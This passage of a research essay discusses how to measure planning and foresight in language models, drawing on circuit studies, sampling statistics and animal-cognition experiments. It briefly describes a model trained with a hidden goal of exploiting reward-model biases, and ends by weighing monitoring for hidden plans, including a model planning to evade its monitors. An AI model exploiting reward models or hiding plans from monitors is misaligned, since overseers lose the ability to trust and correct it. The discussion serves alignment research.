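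*Catching One in Five* (2026) documents how much a different kind of detector can miss. The detector was an AI judge that looked for mistakes by AI agents handling transactions. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. No statistical correction could have recovered those defects from the judge's reports alone.

### Correcting for missed plans and false alarms

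If a method does report some planning, researchers can correct the figure, provided they know how often the method is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of real plans that the method detects. Specificity is the share of cases without a plan that it correctly reports as having none. The observed share of planning is then made up of real plans and false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

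Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. Suppose a method has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95, and reports planning in 50% of cases. The true share is then 0.45 / 0.65, or about 69%. To check this, imagine 100 cases, 69 of them with a plan. The method would detect about 48 of the 69 and raise one or two false alarms among the other 31, for a total of about 50.

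The correction works well here because the method is fairly accurate. It becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). Suppose a method detects only 30% of plans and reports planning in 10% of cases. The true share is 20% if its specificity is 0.95, but 9% if it is 0.92 and 29% if it is 0.98. Researchers would need to know the specificity very precisely for the corrected estimate to be useful.

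False alarms matter most when planning is rare. A method with a specificity of 0.95 would report planning in 5% of cases even if the model never planned. False alarms are also more likely when a method tests many candidates. Nainani and colleagues test groups of features for each word the model predicts, and count it as planning if any group passes. If there were 20 groups, each with an independent 2% chance of passing by accident, the method would report a plan for about a third of the words where there was none.

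### How could researchers measure the error rates?

The most direct way to measure the method's sensitivity is to build models that are known to plan and see how often it detects the planning. Researchers could train many small models, some on tasks that require preparation, like the sine task Wu and colleagues used, and have someone apply the method without knowing which models plan.

Lindsey and colleagues set a precedent in the Haiku study, where they also examined a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. One supposed bias was toward poems that end with a verse about the task itself. The model added such a verse about 85% of the time. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features related to reward-model biases, the probability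 that the model would start one fell from about 48% to 12%.

Another result shows that a planted goal is an imperfect reference. The model had also learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, even for soup. Features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this, and most of the contribution came from features that are active in ordinary recipes. Knowing which behaviour they had trained into the model didn't tell the researchers which mechanism would produce it. Similarly, training a model on a task that seems to require planning doesn't guarantee that it plans, so researchers would need independent evidence that it does.

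Planted plans may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the general point that using more known cases reduces random error but doesn't justify assuming they resemble the cases of interest. If the plans in purpose-built models are unusually clear, researchers will overestimate the method's sensitivity and underestimate how often ordinary models plan.

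To measure specificity, researchers need cases where there is nothing to plan. A simple example is a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6. A closer match for rhyming is the line break after the second line of a couplet, where no rhyme is due. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the known cases between positives and negatives that makes the final estimate as precise as possible. If planning turns out to be rare, more of the known cases should probably be negatives, because errors in specificity then affect the result more.

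### Why 100 samples can be worth 15

The formulas so far treat every observation as independent, but researchers often run a model many times on the same few prompts. Ma and Rui sampled 20 second lines for each of five pairs of first lines, for a total of 100 observations per test. Some pairs may be much easier to redirect than others, and the twentieth sample from one pair adds little evidence about the others.

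If *N* is the total number of samples, *m* is the number per prompt, and *ρ* is the correlation between samples from the same prompt, the samples are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only an illustration, it makes a big difference how researchers divide the samples:

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Total samples | Worth in independent samples |
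|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 15 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 53 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Increasing the samples tenfold with the same five prompts adds almost nothing, because what is missing is information about other prompts.

Ma and Rui handle this well for their main result. They resample whole pairs of lines, repeatedly drawing five from the original five with replacement, to see how much the result varies. This gave the interval of 48% to 78% for Gemma-3-27B at its best layer. Treating the 100 samples as independent would have given about 53% to 72%. The difference suggests that the correlation between samples from the same pair is nearer 0.1 than 0.3, which would make the 100 samples about as informative as 35 to 40 independent ones. However, five pairs are too few to estimate this correlation reliably.

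The intervals reported for the tests on all layers at once do assume that the samples are independent. For the two middle-sized Gemma-3 models, where no rhymes changed, the interval runs from 0% to 4%. If the 100 samples carried only as much information as 15 independent ones, the upper limit would be nearly 20%. That is still far below the 67% for the largest model, so the contrast would remain.

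### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have had this problem for decades. In a typical experiment, many people respond to the same small set of words, and researchers want to draw conclusions about words in general. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out that researchers usually treated the people as a sample but the words as fixed, as if no other words existed. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers, 1999) says the criticism profoundly affected how researchers analysed such experiments, though the paper is mainly about misconceptions that arose in the process.

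*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates the fallacy with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but the usual analysis supports only the first. In much the same way, evidence that Haiku planned one couplet does not establish that it plans its couplets in general.

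The effect on the statistics can be large. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, some tests produced false positives at ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. When Westfall and colleagues reanalysed real brain-imaging data, they found that the usual method had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200% in most datasets. Their simulations showed the inflation was worst with many participants and few stimuli. Extra participants made researchers more confident about those particular stimuli, much as extra samples would make Ma and Rui more confident about five pairs of lines.

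In *The generalizability crisis*, Tal Yarkoni extends the argument from stimuli to everything else that researchers want to generalise over, including tasks and research sites. In studies of planning, the number of task types is therefore a sample size too. Maar and colleagues found planning on both of the tasks they tried. If they had drawn those two at random from a long list, the result would still be compatible with planning on only 22% of the list, because two successes would then happen 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). They didn't draw them at random, so the result doesn't support even that lower limit. Testing more models or more rhymes can't make up for having so few tasks, chosen non-randomly.

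### Measuring how far a mechanism reaches

Random samples can show how often a model plans, but not whether it uses the same mechanism each time. Researchers could adapt two tests from the Haiku study to check whether the mechanism is the same.

Lindsey and colleagues measured how much Claude's processing has in common across languages. They had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each layer and pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either. They did the same with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline, since some features are active in almost any text. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, where the processing seems to depend least on the language.

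Researchers could measure how much the features that carry plans overlap between two tasks, such as rhyming and programming. If 40 features carried plans in rhyming and 50 in programming, with 15 in both, the overlap would be 15 of 75 distinct features, or 20%. They would compare this with the overlap for similar text where the model wasn't planning.

Studies of whether tasks share a mechanism should count features by their influence, not just by whether they are active. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in three languages, 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. Feature counts can also understate sharing, because a feature-finding network may split one concept into several narrow features. Two tasks could then use the same mechanism without appearing to share it. Lindsey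 and colleagues therefore regard the generality they measured as a lower bound.

The other test starts from one mechanism and searches for it in ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues found this way that Haiku's feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in journal citations. In one citation, the feature helps Haiku work out the year of volume 36 of a journal by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This showed that the feature does a similar job in a setting they hadn't chosen in advance.

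A search for planning would be harder, because the features that carry plans are often active for other reasons. A "rabbit" feature presumably responds to most mentions of rabbits. Researchers would have to find places where such a feature is active *before* the word appears, then suppress it and see whether the text changes. They should choose these places at random from all those where the feature is active, because the strongest examples can reveal what a feature can do but not how often it does it.

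### A protocol for the missing study

A study that combined these methods could go roughly as follows:

1. State the claim as a quantity, such as the share of answers in deployed use that contain at least one plan reaching two or more words ahead. Joshi and colleagues call this the estimand.
2. Divide the population into task types and draw inputs at random within each, including ones that the model gets wrong.
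3. Fix the criteria before looking at the results. These include what counts as a plan, how strongly to intervene, and how to treat unclear cases. If the strength of an intervention needs tuning, tune it on separate inputs.
4. Include negative controls, both inputs with nothing to plan and interventions that shouldn't work.
5. Run a cheap test on every input, and a full circuit analysis on a random subsample.
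6. Repeat the study in several model families and, where possible, in models that differ only in their random starting points.
7. Publish the results for every input, including unclear ones, and weight the task types by how common they are in the population.

Ma and Rui's controls are worth copying. Besides patching in activity from a line with a different rhyme, they tried replacing the activity with zeros and with activity from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These two replacements rarely, if ever, produced the other rhyme, so disruption alone doesn't explain their results. Nainani and colleagues' method needs a similar control even more, because they look for changes in the text that a random disturbance might also cause. Suppressing unrelated features just as strongly would show how often that happens.

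The quick test is necessary because circuit analysis takes a few hours per input. At three hours each, 1,000 inputs would take one person about a year and a half. A probe or a single intervention takes far less work, but it isn't reliable on its own, as the misleading probe results at the line break showed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a way to combine the two kinds of test. It takes the result of the careful analysis on the subsample and adjusts it by how unusual the subsample looks on the cheap test:

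estimate = careful share in the subsample + *λ* × (cheap share in all inputs − cheap share in the subsample)

The weight *λ* is larger the better the two tests agree. Suppose the careful analysis finds planning in 24% of the subsample, while the quick test finds it in 34% of the subsample and 30% of all inputs. The subsample seems to contain slightly too much planning, so with a *λ* of 1 the estimate falls by 4 points to 20%. This correction doesn't require the quick test to be accurate, but it assumes the careful analysis is correct, so researchers would still have to adjust for plans that circuit analysis misses.

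Suppose researchers test 20 task types with 50 inputs each and run circuit analysis on 200 of the 1,000 inputs. The margin of error from circuit analysis alone would be about 7 percentage points. Adding a quicker test that has a correlation of 0.7 with circuit analysis would reduce the margin to about 5 points. These margins apply if the 20 types make up the whole population and are equally common. If they are a random selection from a much longer list, the differences between types matter more. For example, if the share of planning in each type typically differs from the average by 30 points, the margin would be at least 13 points however many inputs the researchers tested per type. They could reduce that minimum only by adding types.

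*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to combine all these uncertainties in one interval. It estimates how often different reviewers of the same paper make similar points, using an AI classifier that had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The analysis resamples the papers 10,000 times, varying the classifier's sensitivity and specificity each time, and recalculates the share of similar pairs corrected for classifier error. A planning study could do the same with task types in place of papers. But it could not assume that error rates are the same everywhere, because a method that works well on rhymes may miss most plans in essays.

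The number of models the study needs depends on the claim. One is enough for a claim about a particular deployed model, but a claim about language models in general needs many, and as Trott points out, it isn't clear what a representative sample would be. Even within one design, models trained from different random starting points are worth including. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how the small Pythia models use context to work out the meaning of an ambiguous word. It concludes that models with the same design and training data may develop the same ability through different mechanisms. For now, researchers could make this comparison mainly in small models, which may not plan much.

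## Would many local planning mechanisms amount to foresight?

If researchers sampled tasks properly and found that a model plans on most of them, but mostly through separate circuits, it still wouldn't be obvious whether the model has foresight. This question may already apply to the Qwen-3 models, whose planning abilities Hanna and Ameisen describe as piecemeal.

One possible answer is that foresight requires a single mechanism that serves many tasks, so a model with a hundred separate planning circuits would have many skills but not foresight. A more permissive answer is that a collection of local mechanisms is foresight if it covers enough tasks. Someone could also credit foresight only by domain, so that a model might have it about rhymes but not about conversations.

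The psychologists Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, come fairly close to the single-mechanism position. They treat foresight as part of a general faculty, "mental time travel", with which people relive past events and imagine future ones. But they think this faculty has several parts, which they compare to a theatre production. A stage (roughly, working memory) holds the imagined event, a playwright recombines familiar elements into new scenes, a director compares different versions, and an executive producer suppresses impulses that would interfere with the plan. The faculty is general because these parts can work together on almost any future event.

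Mathias Osvath and Can Kabadayi, who study ravens, define flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal can't currently perceive, in domains where it has no inborn tendency to do the right thing. This definition fits the permissive position because it doesn't specify how many mechanisms make the decisions.

*Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) supports crediting a system with foresight domain by domain. It argues that cognitive skills aren't necessarily linked, so a species can do well at one and poorly at another. Among writers on AI, Hanna and Ameisen are closest to this view, because they report planning task by task and explain each result by the model's size and training.

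Researchers have argued about the same question in animals for about twenty years, and they have tested their answers.

### Jays, apes and ravens

Western scrub-jays hide food and retrieve it later. In a 2007 experiment described in the review *Time in mind*, eight jays learned that one room reliably provided breakfast and another didn't. During training they had only powdered food, which they couldn't hide, so they couldn't learn by trial and error where hiding food was useful. Then one evening they unexpectedly got whole food items. On average they hid about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, although they weren't hungry at the time.

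The jays seem to have provided for the next morning at the first opportunity. But jays evolved to hide food, and hiding food can look more far-sighted than it is. Suddendorf and Corballis cite rats that kept storing food in places where it was repeatedly stolen or spoiled, though they avoided those places when searching for food. Young jays hide all kinds of objects long before they start retrieving them. The adults in the experiment may therefore have had a mechanism that works only for food storage. The finding also may not extend to all jays. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, Canada jays didn't show the same preference, and some results in this area have failed to replicate.

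Mulcahy and Call, in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), tested whether bonobos and orangutans would save tools, rather than food, for later. The apes first learned to use a tool to get grapes out of an apparatus. The researchers then blocked the apparatus, offered two suitable and six unsuitable tools, and sent the apes to a waiting room for an hour. The apes came back with a suitable tool in 7 of 16 trials on average, compared with 4 expected by chance, and one orangutan did so in 15. The best orangutan and the best bonobo still beat chance after a 14-hour delay.

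The apes may simply have come to like the tool because it led to grapes. To test this, Mulcahy and Call rewarded four new apes for bringing back the right tool without letting them use it, and these apes did worse. Suddendorf and Corballis are unconvinced, and I think they are right. Two of the four never brought the tool back, so they never discovered the reward, and the other two did exactly as well as two of the apes in the first experiment. The right tool was also the same in every trial, so an ape could succeed by always picking it.

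Suddendorf and Corballis also point out that the apes presumably wanted grapes throughout. The ape study therefore doesn't test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which dates from the 1980s and holds that animals can't act for a need they don't currently feel. Some of the jay studies do test it, and the 2024 review counts them as clear evidence against it.

Ravens don't normally use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. For *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath therefore trained five ravens to open a box with a stone, to exchange a token for food, or both. Later they offered the ravens the useful object alongside three useless ones, but the ravens could use it only after a delay.

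| Situation | Stone for the box | Token for bartering |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | Chosen and used in 79% of trials | Chosen 143 times out of 144; 78% of chosen tokens exchanged |
| 17-hour delay | Chosen and used in 89% | Chosen and exchanged in 96% |
| 15-minute delay, with a small treat also on offer | Chosen in 74% | Chosen in 73% |
| No delay, with the same treat on offer | Chosen in 100% | Chosen in 100% |

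The ravens chose the useful object in all eight of their first trials. Guessing would produce that result about once in 65,000 attempts. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that ravens can plan across domains as well as apes can. They also argue that a fixed liking for the object can't explain these choices, because having to wait changed how often the ravens chose it.

### Could learned associations produce the same results?

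Critics including Suddendorf and Jonathan Redshaw objected that the ravens might still have relied on association. By the time of the test, each raven in the bartering task had exchanged the token for food 35 times, so it had good reason to value the token even the first time it chose in that setting.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this objection with a simulation of both the ape and the raven studies. In the model, an animal learns two kinds of value: *v*, the value of an action in a given situation, and *w*, the value of being in the situation at all. After each action, both move towards the value of what came next:

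change in *v* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

change in *w* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of the next situation, *w*′ is its learned value, and *α* is the speed of learning. Lind set *α* to 0.2 and the value of the good food to 6. If *w* starts at zero for every situation, standing at the apparatus with the tool is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 after the first reward. The next time the animal picks up the tool and reaches the apparatus, the tool gains part of that value and is worth 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. After enough rewards, the tool is worth nearly as much as the food.

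The simulated animal chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^*v*, where *v* is the action's value. If taking the tool has a value of 5 and taking each of three useless objects has a value of 1, it takes the tool about 95% of the time. It makes this choice without representing the later visit to the apparatus.

The simulations reproduced the main results. Simulated ravens did better than simulated apes, as the real ones did, because they had more training and had already learned that the other objects were useless. They also chose the useful object more often when there was no delay, a result that Kabadayi and Osvath had taken as evidence against association. Without a delay, every correct choice led straight to food, so the object's value rose faster. A simpler model that learned only *v* couldn't reproduce either study.

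The model underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone, and it fitted the control experiment on apes worst. Nobody knows what values the real animals started with, so the comparison can't be exact. The model also doesn't cover jays storing food. Lind concludes only that associative learning could explain the ape and raven results, and this seems right.

In the model, the tool and the token gain their value through separate chains of experience. The same learning rule builds both chains, but practice with the tool does not change the token's value. An animal can therefore succeed in two unrelated domains without a planning mechanism that covers both. Similarly, a single training procedure may well build many separate circuits in a language model.

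### A test that both sides designed

The dispute led to a better experiment. For *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues brought together researchers, including Suddendorf, who had published opposing interpretations of the earlier work, and registered their experimental plan in advance.

The crows learned to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each with its own apparatus. They then learned a routine with only the stick and its apparatus. A crow saw the baited apparatus for a minute, waited five minutes in another compartment, chose one of five objects, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes later. In the test, the apparatus was sometimes the one for the stone and sometimes the one for the hook, so the right tool in one trial was wrong in the next. The stick, which had earned the most food in the routine so far, was always wrong.

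Of the nine crows that began training, four reached the test. Three of them chose correctly in 9, 7 and 7 out of 10 trials, and the fourth in 3. Chance would give 2. A general preference for one tool can't explain the three successes.

A crow could still pass without thinking about the future, by remembering the last apparatus it saw and picking the tool that goes with it. Similarly, a model writing a rhyme may attend back to a cue instead of holding a plan. As a control, Boeckle and colleagues suggest visibly removing or destroying the apparatus after the crow has seen it, then checking whether the crow stops choosing the tool.

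Several standards came out of this dispute, and most of them have a version for language models:

| Standard | What it rules out in animals | Version for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Test behaviour that the species didn't evolve | A special adaptation, such as food storage | Use problems unlike those common in the training data |
| Count first attempts | Learning during the test | Start each trial afresh, with no worked examples |
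| Change which option is right from trial to trial | A fixed preference | Keep the candidate words the same but change the goal |
| Cancel the future event | A response to a remembered cue | Withdraw the goal and see whether the earlier steps change |
| Test one animal in several domains | A single narrow skill | Test one model on many tasks, including new combinations |
| Test a need the animal doesn't feel yet | Action on a present desire | No clear equivalent |

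Some tests of foresight are easier to apply to models than to people or animals. A researcher can restart a model thousands of times with no memory of earlier trials, and can intervene directly on the supposed plan. It is harder to test a model's first attempt at a problem, because a problem that is new to the researcher may have appeared many times in the training text. The best human comparison is probably in Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence*, which reports that by the age of four, children can choose the right key for a box they have never seen, using only their experience with similar boxes elsewhere. Animals have usually needed repeated exposure to the same materials.

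### Who has to prove what?

In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. This rule, known as Morgan's canon, is better understood as a rule about the burden of proof than as a claim that the lower explanation is probably true, though people often read it the second way. Under the canon, anyone who credits an animal with foresight must first rule out simpler explanations, and until then the question stays open. Suddendorf and Corballis applied it this way in 2007. They saw no need to abandon the hypothesis that only humans travel mentally in time, but they also said that nobody could firmly conclude that other animals don't.

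It is easy to treat an ability that hasn't been shown as absent. An earlier study had found that great apes couldn't save an object and exchange it for food after a long delay, and Suddendorf and Corballis cited this as evidence of "surprisingly poor" foresight. *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) repeated the study and found that chimpanzees and orangutans could do it. The apes had been given a lot of training with the object, so the result doesn't establish foresight, but it removes a piece of evidence against it.

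Demanding several controls makes this kind of error more likely. If an animal with real foresight has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it passes all four only 41% of the time. *A short natural history of mental time travels* (2024) also objects that the psychologist Endel Tulving defined the underlying kind of memory partly to set humans apart, which was useful for studying people but less useful for studying how cognition evolved.

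Using the same standard for humans and animals helps. Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014), in *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*, reviewed experiments in which a subject has to pick up a tool for later use, and concluded that some, but not all, great apes show mental time travel by the criteria used for preschool children. Corballis has changed his position, and in *Language, Memory, and Mental Time Travel* (2019) he argues that the origins of mental time travel may go far back in evolution, citing the raven study among the evidence.

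But researchers can also attribute foresight too readily. Lind complains that they often control only for the simplest kind of association, so they rule out association too soon. A study that Boeckle and colleagues cite shows why this matters. Children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they had reason to value, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at random, even though they remembered the problem. All the children would have passed an easier test with one valuable object and several useless ones.

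It is also unclear what counts as the "lower" explanation. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) discusses the claim that association alone can explain all intelligent behaviour in animals, and cites as evidence against it chicks that can find their way round a barrier with no prior experience. Lind considers association powerful and points to programs that beat people at Go and chess. But those programs also search through possible future moves, so they don't show what association can do without looking ahead.

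The canon is a good reason to rule out cues and improvisation before crediting a language model with a plan. It is less helpful for deciding between one shared mechanism and many local ones. Each local circuit is simpler than a general planner, but a theory with a thousand circuits isn't obviously simpler than a theory that explains the same behaviour with one planner.

### People plan unevenly too

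If foresight required planning well on every task, people would lack it. In *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, Martin-Ordas (2020) gave 30 adults a problem modelled on how chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo fish for termites. The chimpanzees bring one tool to make a hole in an underground nest and another to fish with. The adults had to pierce the foil on top of a tube with one tool and then lift out a bucket of chocolates with another. They could choose as many of the four tools as they liked.

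When the tube was in view, 67% of participants chose exactly the right two tools before they started. When it was in another room, only 27% did, and 60% took a single tool. All of them got the chocolates in the end. They weren't told whether they could come back for another tool, but Martin-Ordas suggests that many didn't bother to think it through.

So an adult who certainly has foresight may not use it when a problem is slightly out of sight and mistakes have little consequence. Language models also plan unevenly, and this alone is weak evidence that they lack foresight. The reason for the unevenness matters more. The adults could presumably have worked out both tools if they had tried harder or if a mistake had mattered to them. When a small Qwen-3 model writes "there are 1 dog", it isn't clear that anything would have made it plan.

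A fair test would therefore vary the stakes and the instructions. If a model starts planning a task when the prompt stresses that the later constraint matters, its earlier failure resembles the adults' laziness. If no change to the stakes or instructions gets it to plan, it probably lacks the mechanism for that task.

### How well does each position hold up?

There is evidence that human foresight relies on shared resources. Suddendorf and Corballis cite amnesic patients who couldn't answer simple questions about either yesterday or tomorrow. One amnesic patient, K.C., couldn't recall a single event from his life but still knew how to play chess. Skills can evidently survive the loss of a resource used in many kinds of remembering and perhaps many kinds of anticipation. If disabling one component of a model damaged its planning across unrelated tasks, that would be similar evidence that its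 planning relies on a shared resource.

Foresight may not require a single mechanism. On Suddendorf and Corballis's account, human foresight needs many parts, and failure in any one can spoil it. The number of mechanisms also depends on how finely we divide the network, since anything from one attention head to the whole network could count as a mechanism. *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the idea that jays and cuttlefish, whose lineages separated over 550 million years ago, evolved similar kinds of memory independently. If they did, different mechanisms can produce the same capacity in different species, so it would be odd to define foresight by its mechanism.

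The permissive position avoids this problem, but it treats foresight as a list of separate skills. Suddendorf and Corballis compare mental time travel to language because both are open-ended, with no limit to the scenarios a person can put together. If a model has 100 separate planning skills, there are 4,950 ways to choose two of them and 161,700 ways to choose three. A story might need three at once, for a final line that rhymes, names the murderer and fits a clue from the first page. A model that had to learn every combination separately would fail on most of them, however many single tasks it could do.

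The single-mechanism position is partly right, because a model that handles new combinations well must have local mechanisms that share something, such as representations that several of them can use. A broad collection of mechanisms would count as foresight if they could also work together on combinations that the model hadn't practised. The crow experiment tested a small version of this, since the crows knew the routine and the tools but hadn't used the stone or the hook in that routine.

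Circuit studies have barely begun to test this in language models. The closest attempt, which amplified features from couplets in children's stories, rarely worked.

Crediting a model with foresight in particular domains fits the present evidence best, but it requires a way to choose the domains. "Foresight about rhymes" sounds reasonable, while "foresight about whether to write 'an' before 'accountant'" overstates what is only one learned skill. A domain should at least be wide enough to include problems that differ from those in training. For a raven trained to barter, bartering with a new person would be such a problem. Even then, "plans its rhymes" is usually a more informative description than "has foresight about rhymes", because it doesn't imply an ability beyond rhyming.

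### Can behaviour supply the breadth?

Tests of behaviour can cover many tasks, which circuit studies are too slow to do. AI agents now complete software projects that would take a skilled programmer hours, which is hard to do by choosing each step without considering later ones. If models can do this in many fields, asking about circuits might seem pedantic.

Success on long tasks is evidence of some ability to manage the future, but an agent can succeed in at least three ways. It may have formed a plan internally. It may have written a plan as text, such as a list of steps, and then followed it. Or it may have planned very little, tried something, read the error message and fixed the problem.

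Repairing mistakes can greatly improve an agent's success rate on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If any mistake is fatal, it finishes 36% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine in ten mistakes, it finishes about 90% of the time, with no more foresight than before. A rising success rate on long tasks could therefore reflect better repairs, better planning or fewer mistakes.

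Planning benchmarks give somewhat clearer evidence. They typically set problems such as stacking blocks in a given order, where software can check every step. Some rename the blocks and actions so that a model can't rely on having seen the puzzle before. Researchers have tested ravens on bartering for much the same reason. But a model that reasons in text before answering may solve such a puzzle by writing out possible sequences and checking them. A high score then shows that the model can plan with the help of written reasoning, but gives little evidence about what happens inside a single pass through the network.

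Written plans matter too, because a representation of the future can guide present choices whether it is on the page or inside the network. People use lists and calendars in the same way. An agent that writes sensible plans for many kinds of task, follows them and revises them when things change has a good claim to foresight, even if every circuit inside it plans only a word or two ahead.

Researchers can test whether a written plan guides the agent by editing the plan. Suppose they replace step 7 with a different but equally sensible step. If the agent's preparations in earlier steps change to match, the plan is guiding its behavior. If the agent carries on as before, the plan may only describe the behavior to the reader while something else determines it. This is a version of activation patching that doesn't require access to the network's internals.

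Tasks that test for internal planning would have to rule out other ways of succeeding. The agent would have no space to write notes and would get no feedback until the end, and some early choices would be irreversible, like a wrong push in Sokoban. Success on many unfamiliar tasks of this kind would be good evidence of broad internal planning, but not of how that planning works. Circuit studies could then examine a sample of the successes. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have studied written planning more than unwritten planning.

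### What does each error cost?

Researchers can be wrong in two ways: by crediting a model with foresight it lacks, or by denying foresight it has. How much evidence to require depends on which error is worse. Let *p* be the probability that the model has foresight. Acting as if it does has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of crediting wrongly. Acting as if it doesn't has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of denying wrongly. It is better to act as if the model has foresight when

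*p* > cost of crediting wrongly / (cost of crediting wrongly + cost of denying wrongly)

A company might be deciding whether to monitor a model for hidden plans. Unnecessary monitoring would waste some money, but a missed plan could do serious harm. If the company judges a miss to be 19 times as bad, it should monitor the model when the probability that the model has foresight is above 1/20, or 5%. The company might also be deciding whether to let the same model run a project without review, relying on it to anticipate problems. If misplaced trust would be four times as bad as needless review, the company should drop the review only when that probability is above 4/5, or 80%. If it puts the probability at 20%, it should pay for the monitoring and keep the review.

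These consequences should affect what people do, but not how likely they think foresight is. A safety team can prepare for a model with foresight without claiming to have found one.

If we wrongly deny that animals have foresight, the harm is mostly moral. Suddendorf and Corballis write that a species capable of mental time travel could suffer from anticipating pain as well as from pain itself, and would need quite different treatment. This applies to models only if they can suffer, and we can't learn whether they can from a circuit for planning rhymes.

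Breadth may also matter less for safety. A model that planned badly at almost everything else would still be dangerous if it could plan how to keep its monitors from noticing something. The monitoring team would need to test for that particular kind of planning, but it wouldn't need to settle whether the model had foresight in general. The tests should use a lower threshold than the general claim requires, because of the harm such planning could cause.
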